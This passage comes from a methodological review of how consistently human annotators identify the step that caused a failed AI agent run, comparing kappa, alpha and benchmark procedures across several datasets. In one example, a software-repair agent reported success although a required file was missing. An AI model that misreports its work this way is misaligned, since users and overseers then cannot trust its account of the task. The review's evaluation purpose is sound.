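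Annotators don't choose steps uniformly. They skip routine entries and look at steps where something visibly goes wrong, which makes accidental agreement more likely. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* illustrates this effect with doctors who reviewed whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. If each doctor answered "appropriate" for a random half of cases, two doctors would agree on 50% of them. If each answered "appropriate" for a random 80%, they would agree on 68%, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Similarly, if every annotator had an 80% chance of marking the most conspicuous error in a run, any two would agree at least 64% of the time, whether or not that error caused the failure.

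If a 150-step run contains five suspicious steps and two annotators each pick one of the five at random, they will agree 20% of the time. Measured against that baseline, 40% raw agreement gives a chance-corrected score of 0.25, compared with 0.40 against a uniform baseline, which assumes that annotators pick at random from all 150 steps.

The appropriate baseline depends on what we want to know. A score measured against the uniform baseline includes credit for narrowing 150 steps down to five, which takes some skill. The baseline of five suspects excludes this easy part of the work, so it is better for testing whether annotators can tell the cause of the failure from the other things that went wrong. That seems closer to what failure attribution is about. However, somebody has to decide which steps count as suspicious, and they should do so without looking at the labels whose agreement will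 be measured.

### Near misses and the choice of distance

Exact agreement treats Cleo's label for run Q, which is one step away from the others, the same as the label for run S, which is 50 steps away. Alpha can distinguish them because we can replace "same or different" with any measure of how far apart two labels are. Artstein and Poesio think this flexibility makes alpha indispensable for some kinds of annotation, but they warn that it also makes the results harder to interpret.

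Krippendorff's worked example shows how much alpha can change with the way the values are interpreted. Four observers gave twelve items values from 1 to 5. For the same answers, alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, 0.849 if they are treated as quantities whose differences matter, and 0.797 if their ratios matter.

For the four agent runs, the range is much wider.

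| Distance between two labels | Source of the expected distance | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 if same, 1 if different | Labels from all four runs | 0.42 |
| Number of steps apart | Labels from all four runs | 0.62 |
| Number of steps apart, squared | Labels from all four runs | 0.68 |
| Number of steps apart | Random steps within the same run | 0.23 |

To get the second row, we compare the annotators within each run, which gives twelve pairs of labels. The labels are one step apart in four pairs, 50 steps apart in two and identical in the other six, so the average distance is 104 / 12 = 8.7 steps. The average distance between any two of the twelve labels, regardless of run, is 22.5 steps. So α = 1 − 8.7 / 22.5, or about 0.62.

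The figure of 22.5 is large mainly because run S is long and the other three are short, so the pool contains gaps such as the one between step 3 of run P and step 70 of run S. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, point out that the standard way of estimating expected disagreement compares labels from different items, so the distance has to apply across items. We can always subtract one step number from another, but across runs the result depends more on how long the runs are than on what the annotators think.

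The last row of the table avoids this by defining chance disagreement as the average distance between two steps picked at random from the same run. For a run of *T* steps, that distance is (*T*² − 1) / (3*T*), or roughly a third of the run. Its average over the four runs is 11.3 steps, which gives an alpha of 0.23. Alpha falls by well over half solely because the definition of chance changed, since the labels and the distance measure are the same.

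Long runs also dominate these averages. If Cleo had marked step 71 of run S instead of step 20, the first row would not have changed, because 71 still differs from 70. The second row would have risen from 0.62 to 0.98, and the third from 0.68 to more than 0.999. A reader who saw only "α = 0.98" could not tell that the annotators were unanimous on just one run in four.

Artstein and Poesio ran into this problem in an experiment on dialogue. Their annotators marked the stretch of conversation that a word such as "that" referred to. When they measured the position of each mark from the start of the dialogue, alpha was at least 0.998. People nearly always mark something close to the word, so any two marks for the same word are close together compared with the length of the dialogue. When they measured position relative to the word itself, alpha was 0.167 for the beginnings and 0.122 for the ends,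 hardly better than if everyone had marked a fixed distance back. Measures based on the overlap between the marked stretches gave 0.45 to 0.55.

Another weakness of alpha is that it compares averages. In run S, the three annotators' choices are 33.3 steps apart on average, the same as random picks from 100 steps would be. By this measure the annotators did no better than chance, even though two of them independently chose the same step. Braylan and colleagues illustrate the general problem with two invented datasets. Alpha is 0.33 for both, but in one of them the distances between annotators barely overlap with those expected by chance.

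Braylan and colleagues propose an alternative, σ, which is the fraction of observed distances small enough to be unlikely by chance, normally with a 5% threshold. On the two invented datasets, σ is 0.26 and 0.98. It works well for tasks with a very large number of possible answers, such as translation, but less well for short agent runs. Two random picks from a 20-step run coincide 5% of the time, so in a run of 20 steps or fewer even identical labels would not pass the test. In a 100-step run, labels up to two steps apart would pass. Braylan and colleagues say that σ underestimates agreement when the range of possible answers is small.

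Counting steps is also a doubtful way to measure a near miss. In the hotel run from the previous section, the verifier's omission at step 6 and the booking at step 8 are two steps apart, but they are different mistakes by different agents. In the LongRCA travel-planning run, steps 73 and 77 are four steps apart but belong to a single output containing the same misreading. A distance based on whether two labels refer to the same mistake would make more sense, though someone would first have to decide which steps belong to the same mistake.

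Work on word senses suggests that grouping related categories can raise agreement. In one study that Artstein and Poesio discuss, agreement on the senses of English verbs was 71% with the dictionary's fine distinctions and 82% after researchers grouped related senses. Artstein and Poesio caution that merging categories afterwards is not the same as giving annotators fewer categories from the start. Researchers who choose the groups after seeing where annotators disagreed can make almost any disagreement disappear.

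A tolerance window, which counts labels within a set number of steps of each other as agreeing, works poorly as a distance measure. With a five-step window, a label at step 14 would agree with labels at steps 10 and 18, but those two would not agree with each other. Braylan and colleagues require a distance to be zero only for identical labels, and they assume that the distance between two labels is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. A tolerance window breaks both rules. It can still usefully describe raw agreement if a study also reports how often labels would fall within the window by chance.

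### Marking every step

Researchers can ask annotators to mark each step as faulty or not faulty, instead of asking for the one step that caused the failure. This avoids categories that change meaning from run to run, and it lets annotators record several mistakes. But nearly all steps in a long run are usually fine, which makes both raw agreement and kappa hard to interpret.

Raw agreement per step is almost worthless as a measure of reliability when each annotator marks only one step in a long run. If two people each mark one random step of a 100-step run as faulty, they will agree about at least 98 of the 100 steps, so annotators can reach 98% agreement per step without reading the log.

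Raw agreement is the share of steps that two annotators label the same way, and some of it occurs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it depends heavily on how common faults are. Suppose two annotators label each step of a 100-step run as faulty or not and disagree about ten steps, so their raw agreement is 90%. Kappa is 0.8 if each marks 50 steps as faulty, but about −0.05 if each marks only five, because they then have no faulty steps in common.

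- If each marks 50 steps as faulty and 45 of these are the same, kappa is 0.80.
- If each marks seven steps as faulty and two of these are the same, kappa is 0.23.

With the same high raw agreement, kappa can be low simply because one category is rare. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. In the second case, two annotators who each marked seven steps at random would agree on 87% of steps, so 90% agreement is only slightly better than chance.

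Artstein and Poesio defend the low score, and I think they are right — for a single dataset.

When faults are rare, agreement on which steps are faulty matters most. In the second case, each annotator marked seven steps as faulty, but only two of those steps were the same. Kappa is also hard to compare across datasets. A benchmark of short runs full of errors will tend to have a higher kappa than one of long runs with rare errors, even if annotators disagree about the same share of steps in both.

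In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people divide a text of 50 utterances into segments. In the first version, they each find two broad segments, but they place the boundary one utterance apart. They agree on 96% of the utterances, and kappa is 0.65. In the second version, they mark many small segments and disagree on three times as many utterances, but kappa is higher, at 0.75. The first version is similar to two annotators seeing the same mistake in an agent's run but placing it one step apart.

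If each annotator may mark only one step per run, the yes-or-no format adds nothing. In runs of *T* steps, each annotator marks 1/*T* of the steps. When the two marks differ, the annotators disagree on two steps, so the observed agreement per step is 1 − 2(1 − *O*)/*T*, where *O* is their exact agreement. The agreement expected by chance is (1/*T*)² + (1 − 1/*T*)². Kappa is therefore (*O* − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*), which is the uniform correction from earlier. With 100 steps, the same labels can give 40% exact agreement, 98.8% agreement per step and a kappa of 0.39.

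### What "substantial" agreement means

Researchers often describe kappa values in words, usually with the scale from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. On this scale, values below 0 are "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above 0.80 "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch gave no evidence for these boundaries. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or no multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of 69 New Orleans patients. Cohen's kappa for these data is about 0.21 and 0.30, so both results count as "fair",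 though the first only just does.

Two annotators who choose the same step in 40% of 150-step runs score 0.40 under the uniform correction, which is rated "fair". Two doctors who choose the same one of four classes 48% of the time are also rated "fair", but it's not obvious that the two results have much in common. The rating also doesn't show whether the labels are good enough to score a method against.

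Other fields have stricter conventions. Artstein and Poesio report that content analysts, who code texts to draw conclusions from them, generally wanted at least 0.8 and accepted values between 0.67 and 0.8 only for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff later described even 0.8 as a low standard. By the content analysts' convention, a kappa of 0.65 is too low even for tentative conclusions, although another scale labels it "substantial". Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate level "little more than a black art" and doubt that one cutoff suits every purpose, but they favour 0.8 if there has to be a threshold.

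Labels such as "slight" and "almost perfect" make even less sense for alpha with a distance function. Braylan and colleagues computed alpha for seven kinds of annotation, using datasets they considered mostly reliable. With the most favourable distance function for each kind, alpha ranged from 0.21 for ratings of emotion in headlines to 0.88 for diagrams of sentence structure. Agreement in Artstein and Poesio's dialogue experiment would be labelled anywhere from "slight" to "almost perfect", depending on how they measured position.

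Agreement figures are also subject to sampling error, and they may rest on a small subset of runs because double annotation of long runs is expensive. If two annotators agree on 20 of 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for their exact agreement is roughly 26% to 54%. For long runs, the interval for kappa is nearly the same, so the grade could be "fair" or "moderate". Reporting the number of runs, their lengths and the individual labels would be far more useful than reporting the grade, because readers could then recompute the score under a different assumption about chance.

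### What high agreement cannot show

Chance corrections such as those in kappa and alpha do not account for mistakes that annotators share, such as a habit of marking the first visible error. The chance term estimates how often annotators would agree if they chose labels independently of each other and of the item. When annotators share a habit, their choices depend on the item, so the statistics count the resulting agreement as genuine.

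Low agreement limits the annotators' average accuracy. If each run has one correct step and two annotators agree on 40% of runs, their average accuracy can't exceed 0.40 + 0.60 / 2 = 70%, because at most one of them can be right when they disagree. High agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since both annotators can choose the same wrong step.

Under Krippendorff's standards, as Artstein and Poesio summarise them, agreement counts as evidence that others could reproduce the labels only if at least three annotators worked separately from written instructions fixed in advance. If annotators discuss a run before answering, their agreement partly reflects the discussion. Long-standing colleagues may also agree because they share an understanding of the project that nobody wrote down, so another team with the same instructions might produce different labels.

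Braylan and colleagues also point out that annotators with similar backgrounds may all overlook a problem that a more varied group would notice. They describe a common two-stage check in which researchers first see whether annotators agree, then examine a sample of the agreed labels to see whether they are what the researchers wanted. The second stage is easy when the task is to draw a box around a dog, but in failure attribution, a researcher who only rereads the run may make the same mistake as the annotators.

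Agreement is stronger evidence when the annotators have different habits. Artstein and Poesio compare two stock analysts, one who usually recommends buying and one who usually recommends selling. They agree less often than two like-minded analysts would, but their advice is more trustworthy when they do. The same should hold when one annotator tends to blame early planning decisions and another tends to blame the last agent that could have prevented the failure. If both choose step 12, neither annotator's habit alone explains the match.

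## How often annotators pick the same step

When two people independently read the same failed agent run, they name the same step as the cause roughly a quarter to three-quarters of the time, depending on the dataset. They agree more often on broader questions, such as which agent was responsible or whether the agent was at fault at all. The studies used runs of different lengths, asked annotators to find different things and calculated agreement in different ways, so a higher figure for one dataset doesn't necessarily mean its labels are better.

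### Agreement in LongRCA Bench

For LongRCA Bench, 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science labelled failed runs independently. Each student read the task, the complete record and the automatic evaluator's verdict, then blamed a role and a step for the failure and gave reasons based on the record. A run typically took 30 to 40 minutes. Of the 1,041 runs in the main round, 747 received one usable label, 286 received two and eight received three. The 294 runs with more than one label give 310 pairs of labels, each pair from two students who read the same record.

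Zhang, Feng and colleagues report that the two students in a pair chose the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3%. Counting labels up to five steps apart as a match raises step agreement only to 50.3%.

| Pairs of annotators | Number | Same step | 1–5 steps apart | 6–20 steps apart | More than 20 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main round, all | 310 | 40.3% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 38.1% |
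| Main round, same role | 205 | 59.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 24.4% |
| Main round, different roles | 105 | 3.8% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 64.8% |
| Calibration round, all | 296 | 24.7% | 13.2% | 15.5% | 46.6% |

If we treat the pairs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 40.3% is about 35% to 46%. The 40.3% may make the task look slightly easier than it is. All 294 runs have a final reference label, so the pairs leave out any run that the reviewers dropped because they could not resolve its ambiguity. Zhang, Feng and colleagues present the results as a description of these runs, not of the whole benchmark.

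The students had agreed much less in an earlier calibration round on 100 runs, where about three people labelled each run and pairs chose the same step 24.7% of the time. The later round used the same definition of the root cause and the same rules for applying it, but the students navigated long records, traced possible errors and wrote down their evidence differently.

If the extra practice explains the rise from 24.7% to 40.3%, some of the early disagreement arose because long logs are hard to read, not because the runs were ambiguous. More practice might raise agreement further. But the calibration runs may also have been harder, and the students did not label the same runs again after their training.

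### Rival explanations and imprecise pointing

Two annotators can disagree because they mark nearby steps for the same mistake, or because they explain the failure differently. Imprecise marking should produce mostly small gaps. Of the 185 pairs that disagreed about the step in the main round, only 31 chose steps within five of each other, and 118 chose steps more than 20 apart.

If two people picked two different steps at random from a 150-step run, the steps would be within five of each other about 7% of the time and more than 20 apart about 75% of the time. When two students disagreed, the figures were 17% and 64%, so their labels were only moderately closer together than random ones. The comparison is rough, because Zhang, Feng and colleagues don't break the gaps down by run length, and random picks from shorter runs would be closer together.

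In 101 of the 185 disagreements, the students also blamed different roles. Pairs who blamed different roles chose steps a median of 42 apart, while the median for pairs who blamed the same role was zero. But about a quarter of the same-role pairs still chose steps more than 20 apart.

Annotators who agree about what happened can still choose steps that are far apart. In the software-repair run where the answer key marks step 133 as the error, the agent reported at that step that it had succeeded, although a required configuration file was missing. An omission has no obvious step number, so another annotator might choose the point where the agent moved on without creating the file, or an earlier instruction that should have mentioned it.

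Most of the disagreement in LongRCA Bench therefore seems to be about the explanation, though large gaps don't show that both explanations were defensible. One student may have missed an early mistake that the other found. A real dispute can also produce a small gap. Separating these cases would require comparing the written reasons within each pair.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the disputes could usually be settled. Two experts reviewed the disagreements, and the final check removed only 60 of 1,200 runs for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. We would expect this if many disagreements were misreadings that a careful third reader could correct. The support is limited, though, because the experts had to choose one step to keep a run, and they could do that even when two answers were equally good.

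Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran their automated attribution method three times on 30 of the runs, using the same model and records each time. Any two attempts gave the same step for between 50% and 57% of the runs. None of the students labelled a run twice for comparison, so we don't know how much of the disagreement between people comes from inconsistency within each person.

### Other agent datasets

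TraceElephant appears to have more consistent step labels. Its three annotators had each spent at least a year developing and debugging multi-agent systems. Chen and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, based on the labels the annotators assigned independently before any discussion.

The 0.64 is hard to interpret, partly because Chen and colleagues don't say how many runs had more than one label. They write that they distributed the runs evenly among the three annotators. At least some runs must have gone to two or three people, because otherwise there would have been no agreement to measure.

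They also don't say how they measured the distance between two step labels. If they counted labels only as the same or different, an alpha of 0.64 means annotators chose the same step about two times in three. If they counted the number of steps between labels, exact agreement could be much lower. In the previous section's four-run example, switching to the second method raised alpha by about half for the same labels.

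For CodeTracer's dataset of coding-agent runs, Li, Yao and colleagues had a second person independently label a random 15% of the runs. Cohen's kappa was 0.73 for the step where the chain of errors began. They don't explain how they applied kappa to step numbers, but the method affects kappa less than the choice of distance affects alpha. If each failed run has one such step, the usual ways of calculating kappa all imply that the two annotators chose exactly the same step in a little under 75% of cases.

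A bigger uncertainty is which runs the kappa calculation included. The dataset also contains successful runs, in which the annotators marked redundant steps and abandoned attempts instead of a critical step. If the 15% sample included successful runs and the calculation counted "no critical step" as agreement, these easy cases would have raised kappa.

Barke and colleagues report a higher kappa for AgentRx, with a mean of 0.89 between pairs of annotators. Three people labelled each of 30 runs. In their list of contributions, they give this number for a dataset with both step and cause labels, but where they describe the calculation, they treat it as evidence that the nine failure categories are well defined. They give no separate figure for the step. Agreement on the category doesn't imply agreement on the step, because two annotators could both choose "misinterpretation of tool output" and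 have different tool outputs in mind.

In *Failure as a Process*, two people labelled each of the 1,184 failed runs, far more double labelling than in the other datasets. Zhao and colleagues report Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 across their main labels. These labels cover the cause of the error and the agent's later behaviour as well as the three time points, so we can't tell from this range how often the annotators agreed on the step of the decisive error. Both annotators also started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which could have led them to the same answer.

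| Source | What people labelled | People per run | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues, main round | Step | 2 or 3, on 294 runs | Exact agreement | 40.3% |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues, main round | Role | 2 or 3, on 294 runs | Raw agreement | 66.1% |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues, calibration | Step | About 3, on 100 runs | Exact agreement | 24.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Step | Not stated | Alpha, distance not stated | 0.64 |
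| Chen and colleagues | Agent | Not stated | Alpha | 0.72 |
| Li, Yao and colleagues | Step | 2, on 15% of runs | Cohen's kappa | 0.73 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Several labels, including three steps | 2, on 1,184 runs | Cohen's kappa | 0.78 to 0.94 |
| Barke and colleagues | Category of failure | 3, on 30 runs | Mean pairwise kappa | 0.89 |

Some well-known collections of agent failures have no comparable figure because they don't identify a single responsible step. According to Zhang, Feng and colleagues, MAST sorts failures into recurring types, and TRAIL attaches error types to stretches of the record.

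With some assumptions, we can put three of the step-agreement figures on a similar scale. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.40 in LongRCA, 0.73 in CodeTracer, and 0.64 in TraceElephant if its alpha ignores the distance between the chosen steps.

CodeTracer's annotators had several advantages over the LongRCA students, so the gap in agreement doesn't show that the students were worse at the job. CodeTracer's annotators wrote the paper themselves, so they knew what their definition was supposed to mean. They had a reference solution for each task and could enter the agent's environment to check an ambiguous case. Each annotator also read every agent's attempts at the same task, so a mistake in one run would have stood out against the others. The runs were also much shorter, averaging between 20 and 44 steps depending on the agent framework. Any of these differences could explain part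 of the gap, and the published figures don't let us separate their effects.

### Agreement on broader questions

Annotators agree most when the question has few possible answers and doesn't require them to find a particular place in the record. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang asked whether coding agents had failed because of their own limitations or because of a defect in the task, such as an ambiguous specification or an unreliable test. Kappa between the human annotators was 0.929. An AI judge that could run code and tests also agreed closely with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.833.

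*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a safety dataset, shows a similar contrast. It contains 1,000 agent runs that were generated and labelled automatically. Human reviewers then checked every run and its labels. They changed only five of the verdicts on whether a run was safe, but they made 165 corrections to the more detailed labels, which record where the risk came from, how the agent behaved unsafely and what harm resulted. These corrections affected 129 runs, or about a quarter of the unsafe ones. The counts measure how often reviewers overruled an automatic label, not how often they agreed with each other.

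Annotators agree more on broad questions partly by chance. In LongRCA Bench, role agreement is 26 percentage points higher than step agreement, but roles are much easier to match by luck. Runs from VitaBench, one of the benchmark's five sources, have only two roles, and in the answer key, the same role is at fault in 82% of them.

If students picked roles at random, in proportion to how often each role appears in the answer key for that type of task, two students would agree about 30% of the time, as calculated from the published role counts. Assuming that the double-labelled runs have the same mix of tasks as the full benchmark, the chance-corrected score for roles would be about 0.51, compared with 0.40 for steps. Choosing the role still looks easier than choosing the step, but the difference is less than half as large as the raw percentages suggest.

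In 84 of the 310 pairs, the students blamed the same role but at different steps. Those labels might be enough for a developer deciding which agent to retrain, but a developer deciding what to change in the agent's instructions would have two different answers.

### Locating errors in written reasoning

Researchers also ask people to find the first error in a language model's written reasoning. This is similar to failure attribution, but there are no other agents or tools, and the record is usually much shorter. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected numbered solutions to physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. They defined the target as the first step that makes a false claim, rather than the step most responsible for the final answer, because they expected judgements of responsibility to be less reliable.

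Six annotators tried the labelling scheme in a pilot study on 18 solutions, after watching a training video and seeing nine worked examples.

- Pairs agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct.
- They agreed 85.9% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error.
- They agreed 43.4% of the time on the exact step, and 64.3% of the time to within one step.

So removing the causal question didn't produce high agreement on the step. Part of the reason may be that the physics was hard, since an annotator who can't check a derivation can't say where it goes wrong. But Yeadon and colleagues found that the biggest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and then abandons it. Annotators had to decide whether a failed attempt counted as an error, and they eventually agreed to count false claims made while exploring but not the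 abandoned approach itself. Agents also try things that don't work, so annotators of agent runs face a similar decision whenever a definition excludes repaired mistakes.

Agreement still differs across the three questions after correcting for chance. If the pilot solutions were about as long as those in the full dataset and the same share were faulty, the corrected scores would be roughly 0.85 for the answer, 0.72 for the presence of an error and 0.33 for the exact step.

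Yeadon and colleagues also report how often people and AI models chose the same step. In the main study, physicists labelled 174 solutions, and two AI models separately produced labels by debating each solution. When the physicists and the models both named an error, they chose the same step 51.4% of the time, against 15.1% by chance. LongRCA's 40.3% measures agreement between people, so it can be compared with the pilot's 43.4% but not with this figure. The pilot, however, covered only 18 solutions and used an early version of the rules.

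### Longer runs and more mistakes

Annotators plausibly agree less often on long runs, because they have more to read and more steps to choose from. The agent datasets fit this pattern. LongRCA's runs average 156 steps and have the lowest agreement, while the runs in CodeTracer and TraceElephant are much shorter and have higher agreement. But there are only three datasets, and they differ in many other ways that could easily explain the pattern.

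In the pilot, annotators chose different steps more than half the time, even though the chance rate of 15.1% implies that the physics solutions were only about seven steps long. The pilot is best compared with LongRCA's calibration round, since annotators were still getting used to the task in both. Corrected for chance, agreement was about 0.33 for the physics solutions and 0.24 for LongRCA, a small difference given that LongRCA's records are about twenty times as long.

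The number of mistakes in a run may matter more than the number of steps. Barke and colleagues listed every failure in each run they studied. Their customer-service runs from τ-bench, a test of tool use in retail tasks, have a median length of 36 steps, close to the median of 33 for their Magentic-One runs. But the τ-bench runs contain about 1.3 marked failures each, compared with about 6.7 for the Magentic-One runs.

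Two annotators who both notice the only mistake in a run can disagree only about its exact position. If the run has seven mistakes, they must also agree on which ones the agent repaired and which of the rest led to the outcome. We would therefore expect lower agreement on Magentic-One than on τ-bench, even though their runs are similar in length. Barke and colleagues could test this by reporting step agreement separately for each source, using the 30 runs that three people labelled.

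### What counts as one step

Agreement on the exact step also depends on how much activity a step contains. The troubleshooting runs in AgentRx, from an agent called Flash, have a median of three steps. Each step is one step of a written troubleshooting guide and contains about eight smaller ones. If Barke and colleagues had numbered the smaller steps instead, annotators who now agree could choose different smaller steps within the same larger one.

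Step counts for the same system can differ widely depending on what counts as a step. Chen and colleagues found that the Magentic-One runs in Who&When average 28.8 language model calls, although they average about 52 recorded steps. Who&When records the choice of the next agent as several steps in these runs but leaves that process out for its other system, CaptainAgent, whose runs average 9.6 calls and about 9 recorded steps. A three-step gap between two labels could therefore cover several decisions in a CaptainAgent run but perhaps only one in a Magentic-One run.

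Agreement can fall when a log records one mistake as several entries, as with the five misread hotel prices. In LongRCA Bench, if every pair of labels within five steps of each other marked the same mistake, merging the entries for each mistake would raise exact agreement from 40.3% to 50.3%. This assumption is generous, since some of those pairs must have marked different mistakes. The other half of the pairs would still disagree, unless the log also recorded single mistakes as entries more than five steps apart.

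## How annotation procedures shape labels and agreement figures

To label a benchmark, annotators usually read each run, often alongside extra material such as the correct answer or a model's opinion. Before release, the research team settles the annotators' disagreements or drops the runs they disagreed on. These choices affect both the answer key and the agreement figure published with it.

### One reader per run

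Zhang, Yin and colleagues had three experts label the failed runs in Who&When in three rounds. In the first, each expert labelled a different third of the runs, naming an agent and a step, writing down the reason, and marking the label as certain or uncertain. Depending on the expert, 15% to 30% of the labels were uncertain. In the second, the experts discussed the uncertain labels until all three agreed. In the third, each expert checked that a colleague had applied the same standards, and the experts relabelled runs where necessary.

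The labels that their annotators felt sure about, 70–85% of the total or roughly 130 to 155 runs, therefore never got a second independent reading. Another expert reviewed them in the third round, but could already see the first expert's answer and reasons. It's easier to accept a colleague's answer as reasonable than to arrive at the same answer alone. In the hotel run from an earlier section, a reviewer might accept step 2, 6 or 8 if the colleague had explained the choice well. The written guideline told the experts to "allow for some subjectivity" as long as they could give reasons.

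An expert's certainty about a label is weak evidence that another expert would choose the same step. The expert may be certain because the run contains only one serious mistake, or because they overlooked another. Zhang, Yin and colleagues measured how often the experts disagreed when they voted on one another's uncertain labels. They have no such figure for the confident labels, so we don't know how often two experts would independently agree across the whole dataset.

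Chen and colleagues used a similar three-round procedure for TraceElephant. Their annotators had an alpha of 0.64 on the step before discussion and agreed unanimously on every label after it. Discussion may well have improved the labels, since one annotator can point out a line that the others missed. But people also reach consensus when one of them argues more persistently, and we can't tell from the final labels which happened.

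The main argument for the Who&When procedure is that it saves time. The three experts spent 84.3 hours on it, or about 27 minutes per run, and a second independent reading of every run might have nearly doubled that. Rereading a random 15% of the runs, as the CodeTracer team did, would have covered 28 runs in about 13 hours. The resulting agreement rate could have been off by almost 20 percentage points in either direction, but it would have given some idea of whether the confident labels were repeatable.

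### Dropping the runs that nobody agrees on

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrajErrBench, a benchmark of 400 failed customer-service runs from τ²-Bench and 86 failed coding runs from SWE-Bench Pro. Three people independently labeled each run with the earliest mistake responsible for its failure, and a label needed the support of at least two of them.

On the customer-service runs, which average 29 steps, pairs of annotators chose the same step 91.2% of the time. The coding runs average about 120 steps and were much harder to label. Qi and colleagues started with 110 of them but excluded the 24 on which no two annotators chose the same step. On the remaining 86, pairs agreed 66.7% of the time.

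The 66.7% comes from runs that the team had selected for agreement. In each of the 86 runs, at least one of the three pairs of annotators agreed, so the figure could not have fallen below 33.3%, even if the annotators had picked steps at random.

The 86 selected runs have 258 pairs of labels, of which 172 match. This means that all three annotators agreed on 43 runs and split two to one on the other 43. The 24 dropped runs add 72 pairs, none of which match. Agreement on all 110 runs before the selection was therefore 172 out of 330 pairs, or about 52%.

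So for half of the coding runs in the released benchmark, one of the three annotators disagreed with the answer key.

The published kappa for these runs also needs checking. Qi and colleagues give Fleiss' kappa as 0.674, which is slightly higher than the raw agreement of 0.667. That is impossible for a single set of labels, because correcting for chance can't raise an agreement rate:

*O* − κ = *E*(1 − *O*) / (1 − *E*)

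The two figures may differ because they come from slightly different versions of the data, since 44 unanimous runs instead of 43 would give a raw agreement of 67.4%. The discrepancy is too small to matter much, and the choice of baseline matters more. If annotators guessed at random on runs this long and the team applied the same filter, the surviving pairs would agree about a third of the time. Against that baseline, a raw agreement of 66.7% gives a corrected score of 0.50.

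Readers could also misunderstand how many coding runs Qi and colleagues dropped. Majority voting produced a label for the step at fault in 86 of 110 runs, or 78%, and the team kept those 86. Qi and colleagues write in their main text that majority voting gives usable labels for 91.9% of the coding runs, but according to their appendix, that figure is for a different label, the kind of evidence that the mistake contradicts. It appears to be a share of the 86 runs they kept.

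Dropping disputed runs is reasonable because if three trained people choose three different steps, a benchmark that marks two of those answers wrong isn't measuring much. Qi and colleagues also disclose the original count of 110, which makes the calculation above possible. However, the benchmark under-represents the runs that are hardest to diagnose, which a developer with a broken agent can't leave out.

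### Disputed steps and the option of no answer

Teams can also filter individual steps. In a pilot study, Qi and colleagues had three annotators look for every mistake in 50 failed runs from Who&When and another benchmark, AgentDebugBench. A step counted as a mistake only if all three marked it independently and cited specific evidence. The runs contained 381 such mistakes, an average of 7.6 per run. Even with the evidence requirement, kappa was 0.538. The team treated disputed steps as correct, so the count of 381 is conservative.

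Annotators agreed even less about what happened to the mistakes afterwards. Qi and colleagues set aside the critical mistake in each run and classified the other 331:

- The agent later repaired 205 of them.
- Another 104 persisted to the end of the run.
- The agent never repaired the remaining 22, but nothing later depended on them.

Kappa for this classification was 0.378, which is a problem for the critical-error labels because annotators have to skip mistakes that the agent later repaired. A typical run had about two persistent mistakes besides the critical one, so misjudging whether one mistake was repaired could lead an annotator to label a different step as critical.

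The kappa of 0.378 is also hard to reconcile with the stated procedure. Qi and colleagues write that they kept a classification only when all three annotators agreed, yet the three counts add up to all 331 mistakes. If the annotators used the categories in roughly these proportions, that kappa means they were unanimous on between half and two-thirds of the mistakes, so the team must have settled the rest some other way.

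Rahman and colleagues let their Traverse annotators answer that a run contained no mistake. Two people read each run independently, a third resolved disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that remained unresolved. In about 43% of the runs that failed their task, annotators found no single first mistake, and Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually. The Who&When guideline would have required an expert to blame one step in every such run, and two experts could easily have blamed different ones.

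Cohen's kappa for Traverse was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake. Rahman and colleagues don't explain whether the second figure includes runs in which both annotators found no mistake, but this makes little difference. Since about 45% of the runs contain a mistake, we can estimate that when both annotators found one, they chose the same step about three-quarters of the time if the second figure excludes runs in which both found none, and about four-fifths of the time if it includes them.

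Both figures are far above the 40% in LongRCA Bench. Traverse's runs are much shorter, and its annotators were looking for the first mistake, not the cause of the failure. At least some of the annotators also saw suggestions from a language model.

### Suggestions from models

Pre-annotation means showing annotators a suggested label before they decide. It can save a lot of work on a run of 120 steps, and a model may detect something that a tired reader would miss. The danger is anchoring, in which annotators stay too close to the suggestion. When several annotators see the same suggestion, anchoring can also increase their agreement without making them more accurate.

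In Traverse, the annotation interface for the science runs showed a language model's suggestions next to each run. Rahman and colleagues included the suggestions to reduce mental effort, and they told annotators to check every step themselves. Science runs make up only 102 of the 2,518 runs in the dataset, and Rahman and colleagues don't specify whether annotators saw suggestions for the rest.

TrajErrBench used pre-annotation throughout, showing annotators answers from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 before they chose a step. The models and the annotators also had the correct task specification and details of the failure, such as which tests the agent's code had failed. To address the risk of anchoring, Qi and colleagues published the share of final labels that matched each model's suggestion. They later tested the same three models as failure attribution methods, without giving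 them the failure details.

| Runs | Model | Match when shown to annotators | Match when tested later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 41.5% |
| Customer service | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 52.5% |
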